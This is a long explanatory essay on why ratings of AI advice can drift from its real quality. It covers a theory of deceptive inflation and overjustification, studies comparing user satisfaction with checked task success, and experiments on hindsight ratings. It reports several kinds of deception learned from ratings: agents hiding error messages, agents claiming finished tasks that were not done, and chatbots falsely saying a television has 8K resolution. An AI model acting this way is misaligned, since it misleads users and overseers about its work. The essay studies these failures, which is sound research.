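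Compared with B, assistant A meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It meets the definition of deceptive inflation because it has a higher overestimation error (1.08 against 0) and higher ratings. It meets the definition of overjustification because it has a lower underestimation error (0.28 against 0.88) and a lower true value. A reduces underestimation by never giving the correct "no" that householders tend to mark down, not by explaining itself too much.

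### Why one of the two failures must occur

In their central theorem, Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best according to J_obs but not J with any policy that is best according to J but not J_obs. They prove that if the facts determine the observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

The proof is short. For every policy, the two average errors account for the whole difference between apparent and true value:

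E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

For assistant A, E⁺ − E⁻ = 1.08 − 0.28 = 0.80, and J_obs − J = 4.60 − 3.80 = 0.80. A policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be larger, because the two differences are equal, and this requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

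The result is hard to dispute because it follows from little more than bookkeeping, but it does not show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much value is lost when it does. A misleading appearance also does not always mean a bad choice. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best action looks better than it is, and others in which training settles on an inferior action that looks worse than it is.

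### Hidden errors and long logs

Their main examples involve an AI agent that installs software by typing commands, while the rater reads only a log of the output. In one example, the agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed attempt loses 5 points. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, but a failure hidden this way loses 6 points because the user dislikes having errors concealed.

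Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of success. Trying with the normal log is worth 3.5 points on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 3.0. But when a hidden attempt fails, the rater sees a log that mentions only the driver, as if the agent had stopped there. If the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it tried and hid the failure, the hidden attempt appears to be worth 4.5 points. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors.

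This can happen even if the rater suspects concealment. With these numbers, the rater rewards hiding errors unless they are at least 83% sure that a missing message means a concealed failure, so a rater who is 75% sure would still reward it.

Greater suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure would value that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it at −2.5 too, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing.

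In another example, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation of NumPy normally leaves no message. The agent can request a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the user would rather not read it. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, while a failed installation and a detailed log each lose 1 point. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to attempt it without the detailed log. But if the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, RLHF trains the agent not to attempt the installation, because the rater gives it credit for the silence anyway. If the rater thinks the chance is lower, RLHF trains the agent to produce the detailed log. Ordinary RLHF therefore doesn't lead to the best policy at any level of trust.

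These cases have close counterparts in AI advice, though the theory does not show how common they are. An assistant that doesn't mention a search that found nothing is like the agent that discards error messages. An assistant that adds five paragraphs of reasoning to a simple correct answer, because users doubt short answers, is like the agent that prints the long log.

### If the developer knows what raters believe

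A developer who knew what raters believed could interpret their ratings better than ordinary RLHF does. Suppose the developer in the insurance example knows that householders are 90% sure of a "yes" and 50% sure of a "no". Let v be the value they place on a correct answer and w the value they place on a wrong one, and assume that these are the same whether the answer is yes or no. The average ratings then give two equations:

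0.9v + 0.1w = 4.6

0.5v + 0.5w = 3.0

The only solution is v = 5 and w = 1. The developer learns that users care a great deal about correct answers, even though the assistant that gave fewer correct answers had the higher raw average rating.

This does not always work. If householders were 90% sure of either answer, both answers would get an average rating of 4.6, and the developer would have only the first equation. That equation fits v = 5 and w = 1, but it also fits v = 4.6 and w = 4.6, which would describe people who do not care whether the answer is true. Collecting more ratings would not help the developer tell which pair is correct.

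Let **B** be the table of the rater's beliefs, with one row for each observation. If a change to the returns leaves every row's expected return the same, the rater makes the same choices. The set of these changes is the kernel of **B**, written ker **B**. The learner can also rule out changes that no reward function could produce, which leaves only those in im **Γ**, the set of returns that some reward function gives. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, the ambiguity, because it is what the ratings leave undecided. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

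The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example but remains in the CUDA example, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. A learner can therefore infer only an average of the values of these two outcomes from the choices. It could assign a very high value to success with error messages off, offset that with a low value for ordinary success, and fit the ratings perfectly while continuing to hide errors.

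Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because under their theory some ambiguity should have remained. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it involved no people or language models, so it doesn't show whether anyone could describe real users' beliefs well enough. The researchers also prove that small mistakes in describing a rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return, but only when no ambiguity remains.

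People do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, although the theory requires it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these probabilities with features, which are broad properties a person cares about, such as how correct or clear an answer is. The rater multiplies how strongly each feature seems to be present by how much they value it, then adds up the results. If a rater overestimates how correct an answer is, the rating is too high by the size of that mistake multiplied by how much the rater values correctness. When people are misled by the same amount, those who care most about correctness therefore make the largest rating errors.

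Lang and Forré illustrate the correction with an early experiment in which an AI controlled a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that the evaluator likes grasping, and training can reward grasping instead. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to distinguish every combination of features that can occur.

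Lang and Forré acknowledge that describing those beliefs exactly is unrealistic, because nobody has a list of the features that a given person uses. They suggest, but have not tested, using an existing AI model to build a broader model that can represent whatever the person's true beliefs and values might be. They also point out that seeing everything may not be enough, since a person can read a whole mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Similarly, a householder who has the full insurance policy may still be unable to tell whether advice about it is correct.

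Even with a perfect model of raters' beliefs, an AI would learn only what people value. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the AI can see all the facts and only needs to learn what to do with them. But an assistant that knows householders want correct answers still cannot reliably provide them if it has never seen the householders' policies.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values who compares expected returns sensibly, apart from some random error. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those the theory predicts. They also show that in some situations no way of rating would lead training to pick the best option. For example, the third of three options might be the best but occasionally turn into the first, while the second always looks exactly as the third normally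 does. Training then picks the second option if raters prefer that appearance to the first option, because the second has it every time, and picks the first if they prefer the first.

The rating differs from the result mainly because the rater does not know how the assistant chooses its answers. Suppose householders knew that assistant A says yes to everyone and that 30% of insurance policies exclude floods. They would be only 70% sure of its "yes" and would rate it 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is its true average value. If they knew that B always reads the insurance policy, they would rate it 5.0. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, J_obs equals J if the rater knows how the assistant chooses its answers, knows how the world works, and reasons perfectly.

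They call this case unrealistic, and it certainly is for someone who has had only a few conversations with an assistant. But it shows that an average rating can be right even when individual raters don't know how good their own answer was. Each of A's users would still be wrong, giving 3.8 to an answer worth either 5 or 1. Publishing an assistant's measured accuracy on insurance questions would bring real users somewhat closer to this case.

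### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem in garages and doctors' surgeries. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term extended an existing classification. Buyers already know what they are getting with an ordinary good such as petrol, can inspect a search good such as clothing before paying, and discover the quality of an experience good such as wine by consuming it.

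Economists use the term in two ways. In one, customers do not know what they need, but can tell afterwards how well off they are. A driver whose car runs again knows that the problem is gone, but not whether the repair was excessive. In the other, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with food sold as organic. Much health advice is like the car repair. The flood question is like the organic food, because the householder wants a true answer and cannot tell whether the answer given is true.

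Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a seller can take advantage of a customer. Undertreatment leaves the problem unsolved. Overtreatment solves it with more than the customer needed, such as a new engine when an adjustment would have been enough. Overcharging means billing for work the seller did not do. A customer's rating after the repair can expose undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run. It does little to expose the other two, and a customer with a needless new engine might well give the mechanic five stars.

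Overtreatment appears to be common, though the evidence is old. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US government survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors and their families may differ from other people in their health or their attitude to surgery, but we would expect such a gap if patients who can judge the advice are overtreated less. An assistant that sends every worried user for tests would also be overtreating them, and most would come away reassured.

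Training an AI assistant on ratings can have a similar effect to paying a mechanic, because both reward whatever the customer can see. This is true even though the assistant doesn't make money by cheating, as a mechanic might.

Economists have considered remedies for hidden facts, including verifiability and liability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with an example of verifiability, the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows about cars can check whether it was faulty. Liability instead obliges the seller to solve the customer's problem.

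Dulleck and colleagues compared liability and verifiability in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Theory predicted that either would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability made a small one at best. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. The experiment did not test public ratings, since buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, not how the seller had treated others. But it suggests that customers' own experience is a weak safeguard when they do not know what they need.

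Lantzy, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) report that doctors have challenged review websites on the ground that patients lack the expertise to judge medical care. The same objection applies to ratings of AI advice. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, in *Credence Services*, found that reviews of credence services, such as medical care, were more likely to contain unsupported claims than reviews of experience services. But patients can judge some parts of a visit to the doctor, such as how long they waited and whether the doctor listened.

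### What users can check, and when

Most advice likewise has some qualities that the user can judge immediately, some that become visible later and some that stay hidden.

| Field | At once | Later | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Whether the explanation of a test result was easy to follow | Whether a new bedtime routine improved the user's sleep | Whether a cold would have cleared up as fast without the remedy |
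| Money | Whether the figures in a monthly budget add up | Whether the insurer paid the claim | Whether an investment that did well was a sound choice or a lucky one |
| Work | Whether a job application describes the user's experience accurately | Whether it led to an interview | Whether a different application would have led to a better job |
| Relationships | Whether a drafted message expresses what the user means | How the other person replied | Whether the friendship would have recovered if the user had said nothing |

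An immediate rating is good evidence about the "at once" column, but it records a prediction about the other two. A single score for the whole answer mixes what users have observed with what they predict, and a clear, confident answer may raise their estimate of the parts they cannot see. Delaying the rating helps with the "later" column, though whether a user gets an interview also depends on who else applied. Delay doesn't help with most of the entries under "rarely or never", because they depend on what would have happened otherwise.

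Which column an answer belongs in depends on the user and the effort they make, as well as on the question. An accountant can see at once that a piece of tax advice is wrong, while most people would find out only when the tax office told them, if at all. The householder may have the policy in a drawer and be able to check the answer about flood cover in ten minutes, but not do it. An assistant that quotes the exclusion and gives the page number makes checking quicker, as the mechanic does by handing over the old part. The householder still has to look at the policy, because they can't tell from the screen whether the quotation is real.

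## How far ratings track checked quality

Users can see some qualities of an answer and must guess at others, so only measurement can show how closely their ratings follow the quality of advice. This requires two scores for the same answers, one for user satisfaction and one from a check that does not depend on users' opinions. Such checks are hard to find for personal advice, so the closest evidence comes from customer service, general knowledge, medical questions and web search, and from longer records on doctors and teachers.

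### Satisfied customers and unfinished tasks

Customer service allows an unusually clear check of quality, because a computer can look up whether the AI agent did what the customer asked. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used a benchmark in which agents handle requests to a shop or an airline, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. For the shop, a language model also judges part of the result, but its verdict changed the outcome in fewer than 5% of the cases where it applied.

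Three paid annotators, all laypeople with no part in the project, read 150 of these conversations and scored each from 1 to 7 for satisfaction. They saw only the messages a customer would have seen, not what the agent did in the database. Here, an average score of 5 or more counts as satisfied.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
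| Panel not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction did not help predict whether the agent had done the job. The 57.5% failure rate comes from only 40 satisfied conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. Even 42% would be a high failure rate for conversations that people liked.

A measure called AUC uses the whole scale instead of a cut-off at 5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. The panel got 0.44, which can't be distinguished from chance in a sample of this size.

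The annotators also scored respect, clarity, how helpful the agent seemed and whether they would return. The correlations of the five scores with success ranged from −0.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The scores rose and fell together, as if they all measured whether the conversation felt good, so they were not five independent tests. The annotators were not careless, since they agreed closely with one another about which conversations felt good.

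In one conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small, purple V-neck shirt. The agent checked his identity, listed the options and said it had made the changes. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7. The agent had done 12 of the 13 necessary steps correctly but left one order unchanged, and nothing in the messages showed this.

This result may not hold for user ratings, because the annotators were not users and nobody in the study wanted the T-shirts. Bodhwani and colleagues also told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Those instructions make the weak link with success less surprising, though it is striking that perceived helpfulness tracked success no better than satisfaction did.

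The conversations were also unusual because they came from twelve versions of one model, four of which the researchers had deliberately crippled. One of these had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet its average satisfaction score of 4.64 was the second highest of the twelve. A real customer would surely notice that the conversation had stopped before anyone changed the order. The panel gave the other three crippled versions scores between 2.7 and 3.1, while most of the working versions scored above 4.

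A real customer would also find out about the T-shirts when the parcel arrived, whereas a householder given the wrong answer about flood cover has no delivery to reveal the mistake. In that respect, the panel is more like someone taking advice than someone shopping.

Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar gap in maths tutoring, where people rated conversations out of ten and human graders checked the answers. Of 31 conversations rated at least 8, 12 ended in a wrong answer. In one conversation rated 10, the problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, for a total of 330, but then gave 165 as its answer. The researchers tested the error rate against a ceiling of 20%, so the result shows that errors were common in highly rated conversations, but not whether they were less common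 there than elsewhere.

### Single conversations and averages

Ratings seem to track checked quality better when they are averaged for each system. Bodhwani and colleagues ran 25 agents, from small open models to some of the strongest available in early 2026, through about 3,700 conversations. That was too many for a panel to read, so a language model scored satisfaction instead, using the same messages and scoring method as the panel. On the 150 conversations that both scored, the model's scores agreed well with the panel's.

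The stand-in's scores were a poor guide to whether a single conversation had succeeded. Conversations it found satisfying failed 33% of the time, compared with 40% for all conversations. But the rank correlation between agents' satisfaction and success, calculated from the published averages for each agent, is about 0.84. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the stand-in preferred the worse agent in only 10% of pairs. An agent that fails most of its tasks is often visibly clumsy too, and this can show in an average over many conversations even when it doesn't show in a single score.

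The averages are much less reliable for agents of similar quality. When success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the stand-in preferred the worse agent in 30% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Developers usually face this kind of choice, since a new version tends to be only a little better or worse than the last. Some large differences in success rate also failed to show up in the ratings. One configuration of Qwen3-32B, an open model, completed 37% of its tasks and scored 5.60 for satisfaction, while GPT-5.4 completed 77% and scored 5.56. A language model that read the agents' actions as well as their messages ranked the agents better, which suggests that much of the error comes from the rater not seeing those actions.

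### True answers, invented answers and refusals

An assistant that doesn't know an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people rate each. They showed 599 adults in the United States replies to 18 questions, such as whether lawyers may lie for a client or what to take for a viral infection. For each question, each participant saw one reply prepared by the researchers, either a true two-sentence answer, a believable false one or a refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and, unless the reply was a refusal, how accurate they thought it was.

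| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 3.7 to 3.8 | 3.9 to 4.0 |
| Invented answer | 3.0 to 3.1 | 3.1 to 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 1.4 to 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |

The ranges cover groups that saw different numbers of refusals. In every group, people rated their satisfaction about three quarters of a point higher for true answers than for invented ones, probably because they knew something about many of the topics or found some of the invented answers implausible.

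But participants were far more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. They rated the invented answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, near the middle of the scale, so on average they seem to have thought these answers might be right. When nothing is at stake, an answer that might be right is arguably better than none. The same preference is dangerous when the question is how to stop someone choking during a seizure, which was also on the list of questions.

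The figures leave no room for honest ignorance to win. Suppose an assistant guesses and is right with probability q. If guesses earn the same ratings as the prepared answers, its average satisfaction is

3.75q + 3.0(1 − q) = 3.0 + 0.75q

If every guess is wrong (q = 0), the average rating is still 3.0, while the best-rated refusals got 1.9. A developer who used these ratings to choose between guessing and refusing would therefore choose guessing, no matter how often the guesses were wrong.

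The penalty for a good refusal is probably smaller than the study found. Its refusals said little more than "I'm unable to answer that question", with at most a short reason, such as conflicting information. An assistant that told the householder "I can't tell without seeing your policy, but look under exclusions" would be more useful, and might get a better rating. Giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals. With four refusals, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

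The penalty also depends on what people are rating. When participants rated the whole system at the end on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, those who had seen refusals gave it about the same score on average as those who had not. Users would therefore penalize refusals heavily with a thumbs-down button under each reply, but a survey about the whole assistant might not show that penalty. Participants also did not think the remaining answers were more accurate when the system sometimes refused, although a system that answers only when it is sure would deserve that trust.

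How confident the AI seemed may explain part of the pattern. Participants estimated the AI's confidence in each reply, and higher estimates tended to go with higher satisfaction (a correlation of about 0.56). The researchers did not vary confidence separately, so people may have read confidence into answers they already liked.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to medical questions. The answers came from doctors on an online health platform or from a language model, and physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's accurate answers as more trustworthy and satisfactory than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about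 as highly as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

The raters had some sense of accuracy, since the accurate AI answers compared better with the doctors' answers than the inaccurate ones did. But fluent, complete writing seems to have made up for the errors. A busy doctor replying to a stranger online may write two curt lines, and a layperson can judge the curtness more easily than the medicine. The participants were also reading about other people's symptoms. Patients would know more about their own symptoms and care more about the answer, but would not necessarily know more medicine.

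### Quality scores that miss what users notice

A weak correlation between ratings and another score does not always mean the ratings are at fault. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their list of links. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared people's satisfaction with such summaries to the kind of automated scores developers use to check them. In a laboratory, 31 people carried out search tasks and rated the summary out of five after every query. On a commercial search engine, about 5,400 users rated 6,589 summaries, also out of five, through a questionnaire below the text.

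The automated scores included faithfulness, which is whether the summary sticks to the web pages that the system retrieved, and answer relevance, which is whether it addresses the query. Across several scoring tools and both sets of ratings, faithfulness correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.14, and answer relevance at 0.12 to 0.32. Even at 0.32, a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 10% of the variation in satisfaction (0.32 squared).

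Most users do not compare a summary with its sources, which could explain the result for faithfulness. But a summary can also be faithful to a page that is wrong, out of date or about something else. If a householder in England asks about flood cover and gets an accurate summary of American policies, the summary is faithful but nearly useless, and the householder may well notice. None of the scores in the study were based on comparing summaries with answers already known to be correct, so the study cannot show whether the users' ratings or the automated scores were closer to the truth.

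The search engine's questionnaire also asked users what had bothered them, with options including "Too Verbose" and "Not What I Wanted". One person searched for advice on the layout of a conference poster, had the summary on screen for 43 seconds, then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. This user ticked "Too Verbose", although the new search might suggest that the summary had missed the point. Whether a text is too long depends on what the reader already knows and how much time they have, and a score based on the query and the summary cannot reflect either.

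Wang and colleagues found that a language model predicted satisfaction better when it was given the user's behaviour, such as time spent, links opened and the next query, as well as the summary. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings in both the laboratory and search engine data, compared with 0.29 and 0.35 respectively without the behaviour. After further training on users' ratings, a smaller model reached 0.46 on the search engine data. Most of the variation in ratings remained unexplained, and some always will, because two people can have good reasons to rate the same summary differently.

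User ratings can reveal problems that faithfulness scores miss. A developer who relied only on faithfulness scores would not learn that the summaries were too long, or that they answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind. Meeting the user's particular need matters even more for advice. An accurate account of tenancy law does little for a tenant who needs to know whether to answer the landlord's letter today.

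### Doctors and teachers

People have rated human advisers for much longer than AI assistants, and in medicine those ratings can be checked against death rates. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed nearly 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors and health care in a national survey. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic illness and earlier use of health care. Over the next year, the most satisfied had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and about 9% higher spending. Among the 36,000 people with mortality data, the most satisfied died at a 26% higher rate over an average of about four years.

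Serious illness could explain why more satisfied patients were more likely to die. People who are seriously ill see their doctors more often, may come to rely on them, and may be grateful for care that healthier people take for granted. They are also more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for the illnesses and general health that people reported, but a survey captures severity only roughly. The estimate of extra mortality is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 5% to 53%. Doctors who please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs could produce the same pattern, and this study can't distinguish between the two explanations. It is reasonable evidence that satisfaction is a poor substitute for outcomes, but weak evidence that pleasing patients harms them.

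Other medical research points the opposite way. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) examined 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. The findings likely differ partly because the surveys ask different things. Patients can directly judge some things that affect recovery, such as whether a nurse came when they rang or whether anyone explained the new medicine. A patient who understands when to take a drug is more likely to take it properly. But when asked about overall satisfaction, patients may also judge the treatment itself.

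*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studies the US Air Force Academy, where confounding is less of a problem. The academy randomly assigns students to professors for its compulsory courses, and all students in a course sit the same exams, so a professor cannot look good merely by attracting better students. Students then take compulsory follow-on courses, which show how much they retained and understood.

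Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better evaluations, so the evaluations tracked quality as measured by the results students could see at the time. But those students later did worse in more advanced courses than students of less popular professors. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam, while others gave students a deeper grasp of the subject that helped them later. Students could not easily tell the difference during the course.

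The wider evidence that student ratings track learning has weakened over time. Early reviews reported a moderate correlation between the ratings of teachers and how much their students learned. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed studies of courses in which several teachers taught parallel groups that took the same exam. Small studies had often reported strong correlations while large ones found little or none, as we would expect if small studies with weak correlations tended to go unpublished. After allowing for this, Uttl and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

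In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested one reason why ratings might not match learning. They randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to one of two kinds of class on the same material. In one, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture. In the other, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The groups swapped formats for the next topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers concluded that students took the smoothness of a lecture as a sign that they were learning well, and struggling with a problem as a sign that they weren't.

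Some good advice has the same disadvantage. An assistant that asks a user to list their debts before recommending anything takes more effort to use than one that produces a budget immediately. A user preparing for an interview may learn more from answering practice questions than from reading model answers, but enjoy it less. The comparison with students is limited because students are supposed to learn, while many people who ask for advice just want a problem solved. An assistant would fail to help someone who wanted a letter to their landlord if it made them draft it themselves.

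### Who leaves a rating

In most of these studies, the researchers had everyone rate everything they were shown, but live products collect ratings only from people who choose to give them. On Meta's chatbot, as described earlier, about one message in a thousand received a heart. A random sample that small would be adequate, but this one depends on who chooses to respond.

Let p be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The share of positive ratings is then

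pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer receives 80 positive and 60 negative ratings and concludes that 57% of users are satisfied. If the percentages are reversed, it receives 240 positive and 20 negative ratings and concludes that 92% are satisfied. The true figure is 80% in both cases. The share of positive ratings matches the share of satisfied users only when both groups leave ratings at the same rate.

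Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, found that most product ratings on Amazon are five stars, with a smaller group at one star and few in between. They attribute this partly to people buying products they already expect to like, and partly to buyers with moderate opinions not leaving ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has usually invested less than a buyer has, so the first explanation may apply less to AI advice than the second.

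This bias cancels out in a comparison only when it affects both versions equally. A version that ends every answer with a friendly question might prompt more contented users to press the thumbs-up button, which would raise its score without satisfying any more users. Users bored by a version might leave without rating it.

The mix of users also affects ratings. Bodhwani and colleagues gave their simulated customers different personalities. Agents succeeded in 38% of cases with both anxious customers and sceptical hagglers, but the two groups' satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A language model produced these scores, but if real customers differ in the same way, an assistant's average could fall because more hagglers had started to leave ratings.

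Nahar and colleagues found that people also differ in how well their ratings separate true answers from false ones. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for those who tolerated uncertainty well. Those who disliked uncertainty also gave higher overall scores to a system that never refused. If they rate more often than other people, which nobody seems to have tested, confident answers would get an even larger advantage in the average rating than if everybody took part.

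Developers can reduce selection bias by asking a random sample of users for a rating and making it easy to reply, or by giving more weight to ratings from the kinds of users who seldom respond. Weighting works only for differences the developer can see, such as age, country or how often someone uses the product. It can't correct for whether a user has discovered that the advice was wrong. If each house has a 1% chance of flooding in a year, only about three of the 300 householders whom assistant A misinformed in the earlier example will learn the truth from a flood that year. They are likely to complain to the insurer rather than reopen an old conversation to change its rating.

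## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

Developers can collect ratings from users at the end of a conversation (immediate ratings) and after users learn some of the results of the advice, whether real or simulated (hindsight ratings). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained AI models on both kinds of rating and compared the resulting advice. RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a version of RLHF in which raters see simulated results before rating the advice.

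### Foresight value and hindsight value

Most advice is useful because of what the user does with it. Liang and colleagues therefore measure its value by what happens after the conversation. Suppose the conversation ends at time k, and the user then acts and lives with the results for N more steps. The user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, and r is how good that is by the user's own preferences. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less.

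Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so the rater has to predict it. Let z stand for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) for the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. There are then two ways to value the conversation, both summed over every possible state s:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

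The foresight value uses b(s | z), the probability that the user assigns to s after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value uses P(s | w), the probability that a world model (an AI model that predicts what will happen) assigns to s. The world model's information, w, can leave out everything the assistant told the user.

The user's state of mind, z, appears in both formulas because the user will act on it. For example, someone who believes their insurance covers floods will not buy separate cover. But in the foresight value, z also determines how likely good results seem, and the assistant has just influenced z. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value either by helping the user decide well or by making the user expect too much. False hopes don't raise the hindsight value, and they lower it if they lead to a bad decision.

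Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and the only one in the shop does not have it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving with nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot tells the truth, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so immediate ratings would favour the false claim. The hindsight value is −1, provided that the world model has the television's correct specifications.

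Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation, described earlier, deals with raters who do not see everything in the episode they are judging. Liang and colleagues focus on raters' failure to predict what happens later, including their own decisions. In the flood example, the false "yes" is harmful mainly because the householder then leaves the house uninsured.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products of the same kind, such as televisions or refrigerators. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot has a list marking each feature as present, absent or unspecified, but the customer can learn about the features only by asking the chatbot. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price.

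The researchers scored each purchase with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1438 / 1438 = 1, and buying the other scores 1438 / 1860 = 0.77. A third television costs $1,010, but the list does not give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third television also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the one at $1,438.

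Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, played the customers in training, and no people took part. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. For immediate ratings, it judged the conversations alone. For hindsight ratings, a simulation first showed it whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, and also tested oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns everything. They collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

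Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but left them worse off. With Llama-2-7B, the smaller of the two chatbot models, average satisfaction reached the equivalent of about 4.9 stars out of five, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since −1 is the only negative score, this means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. Training the same model on partial hindsight gave about 3.8 stars and a true utility of 0.18. The instructions for scoring satisfaction called for one star for misleading information and five for accurate information, but this did not help because the simulated customer could not tell which it had received.

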